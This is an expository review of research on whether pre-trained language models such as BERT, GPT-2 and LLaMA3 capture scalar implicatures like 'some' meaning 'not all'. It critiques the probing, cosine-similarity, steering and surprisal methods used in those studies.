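Schuster and colleagues' system first turns each word of the sentence into a pre-trained vector, from GloVe, ELMo or one of two sizes of BERT. A two-layer LSTM then reads these vectors in both directions and produces a new vector hᵢ for each word i. Next, an attention layer gives each word a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average the new vectors into a single vector for the sentence. A final layer f turns this into one number, and a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The predicted rating is

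ŷ = 1 + 6 · σ(f(Σ aᵢhᵢ)),

which always lies between 1 and 7. Training adjusts the LSTM, the attention layer and the final layer to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and the average human rating. The GloVe, ELMo or BERT vectors stay as they were.

They trained the network on 954 sentences and kept 408 for the final test. They chose among the vectors and settings by repeatedly training on four fifths of the 954 and checking the predictions on the remaining fifth. ELMo and BERT did better than GloVe, and the larger BERT did best. The higher layers of ELMo and BERT, whose vectors reflect more of the surrounding sentence, worked better than the lower ones. Using the attention layer also worked better than using only the LSTM's final state. The size of the LSTM made little difference, and adding the preceding dialogue did not improve the predictions.

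The chosen system, with vectors from the larger BERT, reached the correlation of 0.78 on the 408 test sentences. Schuster and colleagues also resampled the human ratings of each sentence and found that the new averages had a correlation of about 0.93 with the original ones. Resampling reuses the answers of the same ten or so people, so ratings from a new group of ten would probably correlate somewhat less well with the originals. The network therefore does well but still falls short of human agreement. Nearly all its predictions fall between 2 and 6, while some sentences had average human ratings outside that range.

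The network beat Degen's regression, which scored 0.66, under harder conditions. Degen fitted the regression to the same sentences it was tested on, and one of its cues came from human judgements, whereas the network had only the words of new sentences. The network must therefore have used information in the sentences that Degen's cues miss, possibly just which nouns tend to go with high ratings.

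### What the network learned about "some"

A network of this size could also do well for reasons unrelated to the known cues. The LSTM has about 1.1 million weights with 100 units in each direction, the smallest size that Schuster and colleagues tried. That is over a thousand weights for every training sentence. According to Degen's talk, the system's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of the sentences it had trained on, so it had nearly memorised those ratings. Schuster and colleagues ran three analyses to see what else it had learned.

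The first analysis compared two regressions, one predicting the ratings from Degen's cues alone and one adding the network's predictions. If those predictions already reflect a cue, that cue should explain less in the second regression. This was true of the partitive, subject position, modification, earlier mention, determiner strength and sentence length. For the first three, the network's predictions accounted for most of what the cue had explained. Memorised ratings cannot explain the result, because all the predictions came from versions of the network that had not trained on the sentence in question.

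Two of these effects are surprising because the input does not seem to contain the relevant information. The network received only the sentence, so it had no information about what the speakers had mentioned earlier. It may have relied on words like "them", which normally refer to something already under discussion. It also had no access to the judgements behind determiner strength. Schuster and colleagues suggest that weak and strong "some" occur in different contexts (weak "some" is common after "there is", for example) and that pre-trained vectors reflect this difference. This is the best hint in the regression that pre-training contributed something specific to "some", though they did not test the explanation.

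For the second analysis, Schuster and colleagues wrote 25 sentences and made 32 variants of each, 800 in all. The variants differed in whether "some" belonged to the subject, whether "of the" followed it, and whether the nouns had modifiers. One variant is "Some of the waiters poured the white wine that my friend really likes", and another is "The waiters poured some white wine that my friend really likes". The network's average predictions were higher with "of the", with "some" in the subject, and without a modifier, the same directions that Degen had found in people. Other sentences describe soldiers on a midnight raid and chemists oxidising shiny metals, so the network had learned something that carries over to sentences unlike telephone talk. The comparison covers only the direction of each effect, not how closely individual predictions match human ratings.

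The third analysis was of the attention weights. The network gave "some" much more weight than other words in the same position. When "some" was in the subject, words near the start of the sentence got more weight, even with "some" itself excluded. In the 128 sentences with more than one "of", the "of" that followed "some" got more weight than the others.

Attention weights are weak evidence, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. A BERT vector combines information from many words, so a high weight on the vector for "of" need not mean that the word "of" mattered. They therefore repeated the analysis with GloVe, whose vectors each reflect a single word, and found the same patterns. This only partly solves the problem, because the attention layer weights the outputs of the LSTM, which also combine information from many words. The GloVe result also shows that the network can learn from the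 ratings to give high weight to "some" and the "of" after it, without BERT's information about the rest of the sentence.

### How much came from pre-training?

The pre-trained vectors must have supplied some information about word meaning, because an LSTM could hardly learn what "planning" and "opportunities" mean from 954 sentences. It could learn that "of" after "some" goes with high ratings, since over a quarter of the sentences contain it. GloVe's vectors also contain a good deal about word meaning, so BERT's advantage over GloVe needs another explanation. BERT's longer vectors may have helped, with 1,024 entries against GloVe's 100, but the better results from higher layers suggest that information about the rest of the sentence matters too. The amount of training text doesn't explain the advantage, since GloVe was trained on 6 billion words, more than BERT was.

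That information need not include the implicature. BERT's vectors might encode that "some kids" is the subject and that "them" refers to a known group without connecting either fact to "not all". The network could then learn the connection from the ratings. Schuster and colleagues tentatively favor this explanation for subject position, citing Liu and colleagues' evidence that such vectors encode grammatical relations. Because their LSTM produces task-trained contextual features, we would expect it to succeed whether BERT had captured the implicature or only the cues to it.

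*Probing the Pragmatic Information Encoded in Neural Networks' Word Embedding Space* (Chen, 2019), a master's thesis on the same ratings, draws the stronger conclusion that the pre-trained vectors already encode at least some pragmatic information. Chen infers this because Degen's cues explain less once the regression includes the network's predictions. But that network was trained on the ratings, so the regression cannot show whether the vectors already encoded the information or the network learned it in training. *Harnessing the linguistic signal in predicting within-scale variability in scalar inferences* (Degen, 2021) concludes instead that the sentences themselves contain much of the information about inference strength. The experiment supports this directly, since the network's only input was the sentence.

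Several comparisons could help to separate the two contributions, and Schuster and colleagues reported only the first.

| Comparison | Result that would favour pre-training | Reported for "some"? |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe in place of BERT | Clearly lower correlation | Yes, and it was lower |
| Linear probe on the vector for "some" | Correlation close to 0.78 | No |
| Perceptron as large as the LSTM, on the same vector | Correlation close to 0.78 | No |
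| BERT with random, untrained weights | Much lower correlation | No |
| Control labels in place of ratings | Poor predictions of the control labels | No |
| A few dozen training sentences | Correlation close to 0.78 | No |

The linear probe would be a good first test. If it came close to 0.78 using only the vector for "some", the LSTM would have added little. If both it and the perceptron fell far short, the LSTM would be combining information from several words, though BERT might still have supplied that information, as ELMo might have with conjuncts.

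Even a linear probe would need careful checking with so few ratings. On the larger BERT it has 1,025 parameters, one for each entry of the vector plus a constant, but only 954 training sentences. It could fit almost any set of training ratings nearly perfectly, so only its predictions for new sentences would be informative. Control labels may also be hard to use, because they require the same nouns in training and test, and a thousand or so sentences of natural conversation may not repeat enough of them.

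Some of the missing comparisons would have taken little extra work. Degen's talks list averaging the word vectors as one way to represent the sentence, which would have removed the LSTM, but the 2019 talk plots results only for versions with an LSTM. The published code, *Implicature Strength Some*, has one setting that turns the LSTM off and another that replaces the sentence's vectors with random ones. The random vectors would show how well the network does with no information from pre-training, though they are a cruder control than an untrained BERT, whose vectors would still carry information about the words in the sentence.

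Schuster and colleagues leave the question of how much supervision is needed for later research. Training on smaller sets would address this question most directly, much as Voita and Titov's online code would. The published learning curves show how performance changes as the network makes repeated passes over the same sentences, not how it changes with the number of training sentences.

### Why "or" is harder

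Li, Schuster and Degen (2021), in *Predicting scalar inferences from “or” to “not both” using neural sentence encoders*, tried nearly the same system on a second implicature. "Jane or Alex came to the party" suggests that they did not both come, because the speaker could have said "and". The study used 1,244 sentences with "or" from the same collection of telephone calls. People read each sentence with the preceding dialogue and compared it with a copy that added "but not both" after the choice. Li and colleagues ran the study twice, once with a seven-point scale and once with a slider from 0 to 1.

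Inference strength again varied widely. On the seven-point scale, "You're either liberal or conservative" averaged 6.56, and "I don't believe in drugs or alcohol" averaged 1.11. The word "either" generally strengthened the inference, and negation and similar contexts weakened it.

The network did much worse with "or" than it had with "some". Its predictions for new sentences correlated at 0.466 with the seven-point ratings and 0.391 with the slider ratings. Li and colleagues got these figures after changing the network to predict what share of people would choose each point on the scale. They made the change because people often split over the same sentence, some hearing "not both" and others not, and an average describes neither group. This worked better than the two continuous distributions they tried. As with "some", the network picked up the known cues, and its predictions accounted for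 most of what "either" and negation had explained in the regression.

Part of the difficulty is that "or" has many uses, at least twenty by one estimate that Li and colleagues cite. In several of them, "and" is not a real alternative. One of Degen's examples from the calls is "three or four weeks ago", where "but not both" is true but pointless. The cues also accounted for only 7% of the variation in individual ratings for "or" in Li and colleagues' regression, half the figure for "some".

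The same kind of network did well on "some" and poorly on "or", though both experiments used BERT and a similar number of sentences. If BERT's vectors contained a general signal that the speaker means to deny the stronger word, we would expect the network to find it in both cases. It succeeded where the sentences offered strong and regular cues, which suggests that it learned those cues instead. The comparison is not quite fair, because people disagreed more about "or", which makes their average ratings less reliable. Li and colleagues give no counterpart for "or" to the figure of 0.93, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the ratings themselves.

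A better test, which neither study reports, would be to train the network on "some" and then apply it to "or" without further training. The network could not rely on the partitive with "or", so success would be good evidence of a more general signal in the vectors.

Li and colleagues also considered fine-tuning BERT, which they describe as the more common practice, but they trained added layers instead so that they could compare their results with those for "some". Fine-tuning might well have raised the correlation, but it would have made it even harder to isolate what pre-training contributed.

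Li's later master's thesis, *Predicting Scalar Inference and Alternativehood With Neural Sentence Encoders* (2021), used no trained reader, only the words that BERT predicts in place of "or". These predictions showed fairly well whether a stronger alternative was available in a given sentence, but they predicted inference strength only weakly. BERT thus seems to have learned from pre-training when an alternative such as "and" would fit, but much less about when people take "or" to exclude it.

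### Newer models

Few experiments of this kind seem to have been done on newer models. Even *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) examines BERT and GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019. A larger model might well encode inference strength in a form that is easier to recover than BERT's, but the results for "some" and "or" don't show whether it does.

Anyone who repeats the experiment on a current model will probably have to probe the vector of a different word. Most large models now process text from left to right, so the vector for "some" can't reflect the partitive "of" that follows it, the strongest cue Degen found. The vector for the last word of the sentence would be a fairer choice.

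## What do the vectors show when nothing is trained on implicature?

Schuster and colleagues' network learned from people's ratings, so its success may come as much from the ratings as from BERT. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how close the vectors for different sentences are, without training anything. Two studies did this for "some" and got opposite results. In BERT and GPT-2, most "some" sentences were closer to a "not all" version than to a "possibly all" version. In four newer models, "some" sentences were rarely closer to "not all" than to plain "all". The studies used different comparison sentences as well as different models, and the difference in sentences alone might explain the opposite results.

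### Which paraphrase is closer?

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Whichever paraphrase has the higher cosine with the "some" sentence counts as the model's interpretation.

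Cho and Kim used this method in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*. They took 198 single-clause sentences from the British National Corpus, all with "some" in the subject, where people more readily infer "not all". They paraphrased "Some information should be secret", for example, as "Possibly all information should be secret" and "Not all information should be secret". They shortened "at least one and possibly all" to "possibly all" so that both paraphrases would be the same length.

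The test used the small versions of BERT and GPT-2, each with a little over 100 million weights, and took vectors from the last layer. For BERT, this was the vector of a marker the model adds to the start of every input, and for GPT-2 it was the average of the vectors for all the words. The "not all" version was closer in 170 of the 198 cases for BERT and in 145 for GPT-2, compared with about 99 expected by chance.

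Cho and Kim concluded that both models interpret "some" as "not all" when there is no context, and suggested that pre-training text contains enough pragmatic information for them to learn this. They also discussed Liu and colleagues' claim that some information needs task-trained features, and proposed that implicature might come from pre-training in some models and need further learning in others. They argued that BERT builds "not all" into "some", as in Levinson's default account, partly because a preceding question made no difference to BERT in a second experiment.

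The paraphrases make this hard to accept. "Possibly all information should be secret" misstates the literal reading of the original, because it drops "at least one" and adds that the speaker is unsure. "Possibly all" is also an odd way to start a sentence, whereas "not all" is common. Since "not all students passed" suggests that some did, people use "some" and "not all" to describe many of the same situations. A model that learns from the contexts words appear in could therefore give "some" and "not all" sentences similar vectors without learning that "some" tends to exclude "all".

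### Very small differences

The counts of 170 and 145 do not show how far apart the two paraphrases were. Cho and Kim converted each cosine c to σ((c + 1)/2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so scores could only run from 0.5, for vectors pointing in opposite directions, to 0.731, for vectors pointing the same way. They took scores between 0.5 and 1 as a sign of high similarity, but no pair of sentences could score below 0.5. The conversion does not affect the counts, because it keeps the cosines in the same order.

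Converted back, the average cosines in BERT are roughly 0.98 for "not all" and 0.93 for "possibly all". In GPT-2, the average is about 0.998 and the two paraphrases differ by about 0.0004. The published regressions give this difference opposite signs in the two models, although more sentences were closer to "not all" in both. Either the regressions code the two readings differently, or the 53 GPT-2 sentences closer to "possibly all" had gaps large enough to outweigh the 145 closer to "not all".

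Cosines this high are common. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel found that the vectors for almost any two words in context look very similar, because a few entries with very large values dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 2) and (100, 2, −1) have a cosine of 0.9995, but without the first entry it is 0. They corrected for this by standardising every entry, so that none is typically much larger than the others. The problem persists in some current systems that produce vectors for whole texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that where the vectors crowd together, measures that keep a few entries from dominating, such as those that compare ranks, do better than the cosine.

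Cho and Kim used the cosine without such a correction, though they acknowledge that another measure might give different results. GPT-2's difference of 0.0004 could come from one or two large vector entries that respond to the word "possibly". BERT's difference is about a hundred times larger and less likely to come from just a few entries, but it could still reflect wording rather than implicature.

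### Newer models and a different rival

In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) made a similar comparison with LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma2 and OLMo. The comparison covered 121 scales from four earlier studies of people, with example sentences written by GPT-4o. For some/all, a typical set is "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun", "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun". Cho joined the vectors from several layers into one vector per sentence.

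The sentence with the weaker word was rarely closer to the "not" version. Cho shows how often this happened only in charts, but the appendix lists how much the share rose after an intervention on the vectors. The rise was at least 80 percentage points in every group of scales, so the share before the intervention was at most 20%.

The choice of rival sentence is a likelier explanation than larger models having lost an inference that BERT and GPT-2 had learned. "Some pets" and "all pets" differ in one word, while "not all pets" has an extra word and a negation. In Cho and Kim's comparison, both paraphrases had the extra word, so neither had this advantage. Also, "some pets" literally leaves open whether all pets like the sun, so even if a model represented "some" literally, we would have no particular reason to expect it to be nearer to "all" than to "not all".

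The results also depend on which scales are tested. Cho and Kim tested only some/all, and Cho warns in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that testing a single scale may overestimate a model's ability. For many of the 121 scales, people rarely draw the implicature. Someone who calls a garden pretty does not usually suggest that it isn't beautiful, so a model that does not place "pretty" near "not beautiful" agrees with human judgement. A low average share across all the scales is therefore partly desirable.

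The models may still have contributed to the reversal. They are larger, they were trained on far more text, and their vectors came from several layers, some of which may reflect individual words more strongly than the last layer does. Reading direction doesn't explain the reversal, since GPT-2 also processes text only from left to right. Testing both rivals, "all" and "possibly all", on both groups of models would help separate these influences, but neither study did this. If BERT's "some" sentences also lay closer to "all" than to "not all", the choice of rival would explain most of the reversal. If LLaMA3's lay closer to "possibly all" than to "not all", the models themselves would differ.

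Even then, wording could account for the result. A better test would change the first sentence and keep the paraphrases fixed. For any sentence s, define the margin

M(s) = cos(s, "not all" version) − cos(s, "possibly all" version).

A positive margin for "some" means little on its own, because "possibly" might move every sentence's vector away. Comparing it with the margins for control sentences removes most of this effect.

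| First sentence | What it conveys | Margin expected if the vectors reflect "not all" |
|---|---|---|
| "Only some information should be secret" | "Not all", as part of its meaning | At least as high as for "some" |
| "At least some information should be secret" | Usually no "not all" | Lower than for "some" |
| "All information should be secret" | The opposite of "not all" | Negative |

The last control would be especially easy to run. If "All information should be secret" also lay closer to "Not all information should be secret", the measure could not be detecting what the sentences imply. One could also test, without any training, whether the margin rises with inference strength across Degen's telephone sentences. One would still have to check that the margin was not just reflecting the "of" in "some of".

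Controls like these overturned a result for another kind of implicature. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he stopped it in an unusual way, since the speaker could have said "Larry stopped the car". *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, after fine-tuning on general inference but not on implicature. In several layers, a linear probe distinguished the two kinds of sentence perfectly. But this probe had mostly been detecting grammar. A probe was also right 87.5% to 97.5% of the time when the longer sentence was something like "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which has the same structure but no such implicature.

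Butnaru and colleagues then compared cosine similarities. In 29 of 30 cases, the "caused" sentence was closer to a description of ordinary, direct action ("Larry pressed the brake pedal firmly") than to one of indirect action ("Larry threw an obstacle onto the road, forcing the car to halt"). They take this as evidence that the model's vectors group the sentences in the pragmatically wrong way. However, the average similarity was about 0.999, and in this example the direct description has six words, like the original, while the indirect one has twelve. Length may therefore explain the result in this example, as wording may for "some".

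### Pushing a vector towards "not all"

Cho's main aim was to find out whether the vectors reflect the scalar diversity found in people. The method is a form of steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal vectors. If h is the vector for a sentence with the weaker word, the steered vector is

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction and α sets how far to move along it. Cho obtained v by subtracting the vectors for "all" sentences from those for "not all" sentences, using three examples from each scale, and used the same v throughout. A sentence counts as pragmatic if h′ is closer to its "not all" version than to its "all" version.

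Cho sorted the scales into five grades, from A (strong implicatures) to E (weak ones). Uniform steering uses the same α for every scale, while graded steering uses the largest α for grade A and the smallest for grade E. The following figures for LLaMA3 are increases in the share of pragmatic results over the baseline, where 1 would be a rise from none to all.

| Grade | Example | Uniform steering | Graded steering |
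|---|---|---|---|
| A | some/all | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | warm/hot | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| C | good/excellent | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| D | funny/hilarious | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| E | pretty/beautiful | 0.94 | 0.001 |

Cho also computed rank correlations between the scales' preferences before and after steering. A value of 1 would mean the scales kept their order, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. Uniform steering gave values between −0.02 and 0.05 in the four models. Graded steering gave 0.27 for Qwen2 and 0.38 or 0.39 for the other three. Cho concluded that the vectors encode graded sensitivity to implicature, which graded steering can recover.

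The shift towards "not all" was close to inevitable. Let s, a and n be the vectors for the "some", "all" and "not all" sentences, scaled to length 1. The "some" sentence is closer to "not all" when s · (n − a) is positive. After steering, the deciding quantity is

(s + αv) · (n − a) = s · (n − a) + α v · (n − a).

If v were the sentence's own difference, n − a, the last term would be α‖n − a‖². This is always positive, so a large enough α would make any sentence count as pragmatic. Cho's v is shared by all the scales, but nearly every "not" version differs from its partner by the same added word, so the individual differences probably point in similar directions. The same method would also work for an inference that nobody draws. For example, enough steering along the direction from "all pets" to "no pets" would bring "some pets" closer to "no pets".

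The graded pattern also has a simple source, the steering strength α. Cho steered grade A most strongly and grade E least, and the amount each grade moved followed the same order. Because Cho set α according to the human-based grades, finding that order in the results does not show that the models had encoded it. Shuffling the grades before steering would test this. If the results followed the shuffled grades just as closely, the pattern would come from α. The grades are also rough, since they appear to follow each scale's rank within its original study, which puts grey/black in the same top grade as some/all.

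Uniform steering is the fairer test because it steers every scale equally. If the vectors reflected how readily people draw each implicature, grade A should show the largest rise, but the rise was larger for grade E than for grade A in all four models. A higher baseline in grade A would leave less room to rise, but that can't explain LLaMA3's figures, which go up and down from one grade to the next.

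The vectors may still contain graded information despite the near-zero correlations. Steering was strong enough to push most sentences to the "not all" side, which left few differences to correlate. For example, if two scales start with s · (n − a) values of −0.05 and −0.02 and steering adds 0.10 to both, they end at 0.05 and 0.08. Their order is unchanged, but both now count as pragmatic.

The correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 between the orders before and after graded steering may mean that the unsteered vectors already agree slightly with human judgements, since the order after steering mostly follows the grades. But part of the correlation is built in, because a sentence that starts nearer the tipping point needs less steering to reach it. A simpler test would be to correlate the unsteered values with how often people draw each implicature, which Cho does not report.

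### How similar are the two words?

In *A closer look at scalar diversity using contextualized semantic similarity* (2020), Westera and Boleda compared vectors not trained on implicature with human judgements. They measured the similarity between the two words of a scale, not between paraphrases. The judgements came from van Tiel and colleagues' 2016 experiments on 43 scales. Participants read, for example, that John says "The sand is warm", and answered whether they would conclude that, according to John, the sand is not hot. The share who said yes ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the scale.

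Similarity between two words could strengthen or weaken an implicature. If "warm" and "hot" are used in similar ways, "hot" comes to mind more easily as something the speaker could have said, which should strengthen the implicature that "warm" means "not hot". But if the words are too similar, the choice between them may mean little. Van Tiel and colleagues had found no effect of similarity using an older kind of word vector, which is the same in every context. Westera and Boleda suspected that this measure was too coarse and tried several others, including each layer of ELMo.

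Greater similarity in ELMo was associated with fewer implicatures. In the experiment with informative sentences such as "The sand is warm", a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity, measured in ELMo's first context-dependent layer, lowered the odds of a "yes" by about 40%. Westera and Boleda suggest that the opposite effect did not appear because the experimenters' question mentioned "hot", so everyone already had the alternative in mind.

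The effect explains little of scalar diversity. ELMo's similarities accounted for at most 6% of the variation in answers to bare sentences such as "That is warm", and 4% with more informative sentences. Much of this explained variation came from four scales made of function words (some/all, few/none, may/will and may/have to), whose words have low similarity in ELMo and high rates of implicature. Without these scales, the figure fell to about 1.5%.

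Context made little difference in ELMo. In its first context-dependent layer, the cosine between "warm" and "hot" was 0.805 after "That is", 0.815 in the sentence about sand and 0.811 in the one about soup. That layer predicted people's answers only slightly better than ELMo's context-free vectors did, and only with the informative sentences. This may not be a fault in ELMo, since van Tiel and colleagues also found no significant difference in people's answers between sentences such as those about sand and soup.

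Westera and Boleda fitted only a constant and a slope to relate similarity to people's answers, so their analysis gives cleaner evidence about pre-training than a network with a million weights trained on implicature can. But it is evidence only about a condition for the implicature. A model can represent "warm" and "hot" as clearly different without representing that someone who says "warm" means "not hot". Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) found a similar gap in later models. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, they report that models such as GPT-4 capture a great deal about the meanings of such adjectives but do not capture scalar diversity as well.

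### Would changing the vectors change the answer?

Most steering experiments add a steering vector while the network is running and then examine the text it writes. Cho altered copies of the network's vectors after it had computed them and never fed them back in. The results therefore show how the vectors are arranged, but not whether a steered model would start to treat "some" as "not all". Cho acknowledges that similarity between vectors may not fully reflect the interpretations a user would see.

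*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studies another pragmatic inference, whether someone sharing something they made wants recognition or criticism. Each pair of messages ended with identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now", and only the lead-in revealed what the sender wanted. Kwon trained a linear probe on some lead-ins and tested it on others. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the probe was always right at its best layer, while a classifier that saw only which words occurred was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. The probe did almost as well on the base model, so this information came from pre-training.

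The model's replies often did not reflect this information. When the sender wanted recognition, 35% of replies still offered unrequested feedback. Adding a direction to the model's vectors as it wrote reduced this to 2%. But the simplest direction, the difference between the average vectors for the two kinds of message, did not work at the layer where the probe did best. Kwon succeeded with a direction taken from a classifier's weights and applied at a later layer, but did not establish which of the two changes mattered. Cho's direction is also a difference between two kinds of sentence, so adding it to a running model might well have no useful effect.

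No published study appears to have used patching or traced a circuit (the set of components that together carry out a computation) to explain how a model gets from "some" to "not all". Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Entertain, then Cancel*, which intervenes on models' written reasoning about "some" and describes that reasoning as "not a readout of a hidden interpretation". Even for grammar, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) found little overlap between linguists' causal experiments and research that reconstructs a network's computations step by step.

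The closest causal evidence concerns pragmatic tasks in general. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for units (single entries in a layer's output) that respond differently to stories about people's beliefs, intentions or feelings than to control stories. In each of 20 models, they set the most responsive units to zero, up to 1% of all units. On average, this reduced accuracy on pragmatic tasks more than zeroing the same number of the least responsive units. This suggests that models use some of the same units to reason about minds and to work out what speakers mean, much as Grice's explanation of the implicature would require.

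The evidence does not clearly show that these units are specific to pragmatics. Switching them off did not clearly lower scores on general language tests, but it also did not clearly harm pragmatic tasks more than those tests. It also impaired the models' tracking of objects in a story. Two of the pragmatic task sets concern scalar implicature, but Tsvilodub and colleagues report their main causal results for pragmatic tasks together, so the effect on "some" could be large or absent. They leave patching and the search for circuits to later work.

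A patching experiment on "some" could use Kwon's identical endings. One input would be "Did all the students pass? Some students passed", and the other would change only the question, to "Did any students pass?" The researcher would copy the vector at the second "students" from the first input into the second and check whether "The others failed" became a more likely continuation. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that one swap is not enough, because if nothing changes the information may be elsewhere, so researchers repeat the swap across layers, words and pairs of inputs. Since the wording after the question is the same in both inputs, an effect could not come from the extra "not" or "possibly" that complicates the cosine comparisons. The researcher would still need to check that the swap had carried over more than the word "all" from the question.

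## Do a pre-trained model's word predictions show which words carry implicatures?

A pre-trained model's word predictions show to some extent which words carry implicatures. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, measured the probability GPT-2 assigns to words like "enormous" after "The elephant is big, but not". The probabilities were somewhat higher for scales on which people draw the implicature more often. GPT-2 had only been pre-trained, but the words "but not" already show that something is being denied, so the model only had to predict which word would follow. Later studies tested larger models with direct questions about the implicature and found mixed results, and all of those models had been post-trained.

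### From "cheap" to "content"

Westera and Boleda compared ELMo's vectors with human judgements from *Scalar diversity* (van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2016). Van Tiel's doctoral thesis, *Quantity matters* (2014), describes the same experiments in detail. Most earlier experiments had used only "some" or "or", on the unstated assumption that other scales behave the same way. To test this assumption, the researchers chose 43 scales, most of them pairs of adjectives.

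In the first experiment, 25 people read bare sentences such as "She is intelligent" and said whether they would conclude that, according to the speaker, she is not brilliant. Another 30 people did the same with fuller sentences, such as "This student is intelligent". In a third experiment, people listed three words that could replace the weaker word, such as "intelligent", and the researchers counted how many people named any stronger word.

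| Scale | Drew the implicature, bare sentence | Drew the implicature, fuller sentence | Named a stronger word, bare sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap/free | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| some/all | 96% | 89% | 67% |
| warm/hot | 75% | 64% | 70% |
| good/excellent | 37% | 32% | 60% |
| pretty/beautiful | 8% | 11% | 73% |
| content/happy | 4% | 4% | 87% |

Everyone who read that something was cheap concluded that it was not free, but almost nobody concluded that a person described as content was not happy. The rates of these inferences in the first two experiments correlated at 0.91, so they depend much more on the pair of words than on the rest of a short sentence. Only two scales changed significantly, including believe/know, which rose from 21% to 61% with fuller sentences.

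Van Tiel tested the two influences that Westera and Boleda later discussed, availability (how easily the stronger word comes to mind) and distinctness (how easy the two words are to tell apart). The third experiment is evidence against availability, at least as measured there. Nobody offered a stronger word, such as "free", in place of "cheap". Nearly everyone offered one in place of "snug", usually "tight", but few people took "snug" to mean "not tight". Distinctness predicted implicatures better, especially whether the stronger word names an endpoint. With bare sentences, the average implicature rate was 61% for the 21 scales that end in a word like "free" or "all", and 22% for the other 22.

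Some people may answer "no" to the question about the intelligent student because they hear "not brilliant" as a polite way to call someone rather dull. Van Tiel doubts that this explains the overall pattern. People make this kind of inference most readily when the word after "not" is itself negative, as in "not impossible", but the scales that end in such words all had rates above 50%.

These data are a harder test than "some" alone. A model could associate "some" with "not all" without having learned anything about other scales. Lin and colleagues mention a version of BERT, trained further on general inference, that nearly always interpreted "some" as "not all" but treated adjectives on the same scale as synonyms. A general tendency to negate the stronger word wouldn't be enough either, because it would give the right answer for "cheap" and the wrong one for "pretty". Most of the sentences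 have the same form, so a model also can't rely on grammatical cues like the "of" in "some of them" and must have learned something about each pair of words to do well.

### Expecting the word the speaker did not use

When a speaker calls a student intelligent, the hearer has reason to infer that the student isn't brilliant only if the speaker would probably have used the word "brilliant" for a brilliant student. Hu and colleagues therefore predicted that people draw the implicature more often when they more strongly expect the unspoken word. They used language models to estimate these expectations.

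Westera and Boleda had suggested taking vectors from sentences that contain both words, such as "the soup is warm but not hot". Hu and colleagues used the same kind of sentence for word prediction. Their first measure is the surprisal of the stronger word in that position:

S_word = −log P(strong word | "The soup is warm, but not ___").

If expected alternatives produce more implicatures, scales with low surprisal should have high implicature rates, so surprisal and implicature rate should be negatively correlated. The sentence includes the weaker word because "The soup is" could also lead to "salty" or "ready", while adding "warm, but not" directs the prediction towards temperature.

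They first applied this to Degen's telephone sentences. They inserted ", but not all," after "some", hid the word "all", and recorded the probability that BERT gave it. Surprisal had a correlation of −0.40 with inference strength. The relationship was far from linear because BERT gave "all" a high probability in most of the sentences. The probability itself correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48. This is well below the 0.78 of Schuster and colleagues' network, but this method involved no training on the ratings.

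Part of the correlation may come from sentences such as "That would take some planning", where "all" does not fit. The low probability BERT gives "all" in them is weak evidence of how it handles sentences where "all" fits.

### Why exact words were not enough

Hu and colleagues compared scales using the smallest GPT-2 and four sets of human judgements, from van Tiel and colleagues, Gotzner and colleagues, Pankratz and van Tiel, and Ronai and Xiang. Together these sets cover 148 different scales. The surprisal of the exact stronger word predicted implicature rates in only one of the four sets. *Predicting scalar diversity with context-driven uncertainty over alternatives* (Hu, Levy and Schuster, 2022) had earlier found no significant effect of this surprisal.

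One reason is that several words can express the same stronger meaning. After "The elephant is big, but not", GPT-2's most likely word is "huge", while the experimenters had asked people about "enormous". Someone who takes "big" to mean "not very big" will agree that the elephant is not enormous, even if "enormous" never crossed their mind. The second measure therefore gives credit for similar words:

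S_meaning = −log [ Σ P(a) · cos(v_strong, v_a) / Σ cos(v_strong, v_a) ].

Both sums are over a list of candidate words a (for adjectives, 1,000 common ones), and each v is a word's GloVe vector. The fraction is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, with more weight on words similar to the stronger word.

In an invented example with only three candidates, GPT-2 gives "huge" a probability of 0.10, "enormous" 0.01 and "friendly" 0.04, and their similarities to "enormous" are 0.8, 1 and 0.2. The surprisal of "enormous" is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits. The similarity-weighted average probability is (0.08 + 0.01 + 0.008) / 2 = 0.049, which gives a surprisal of 4.4 bits. This second surprisal would rise to 6.3 bits if "huge" were as unlikely as "enormous". It is lower here because GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the speaker denying something close to "enormous", whichever word comes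 next.

| Source of human judgements | Scales | Correlation, exact word | Correlation, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronai and Xiang | 57 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Pankratz and van Tiel | 50 | Not significant | −0.34 |
| Gotzner and colleagues | 67 | Not significant | −0.42 |
| van Tiel and colleagues | 39 | Not significant | −0.17 (not significant) |

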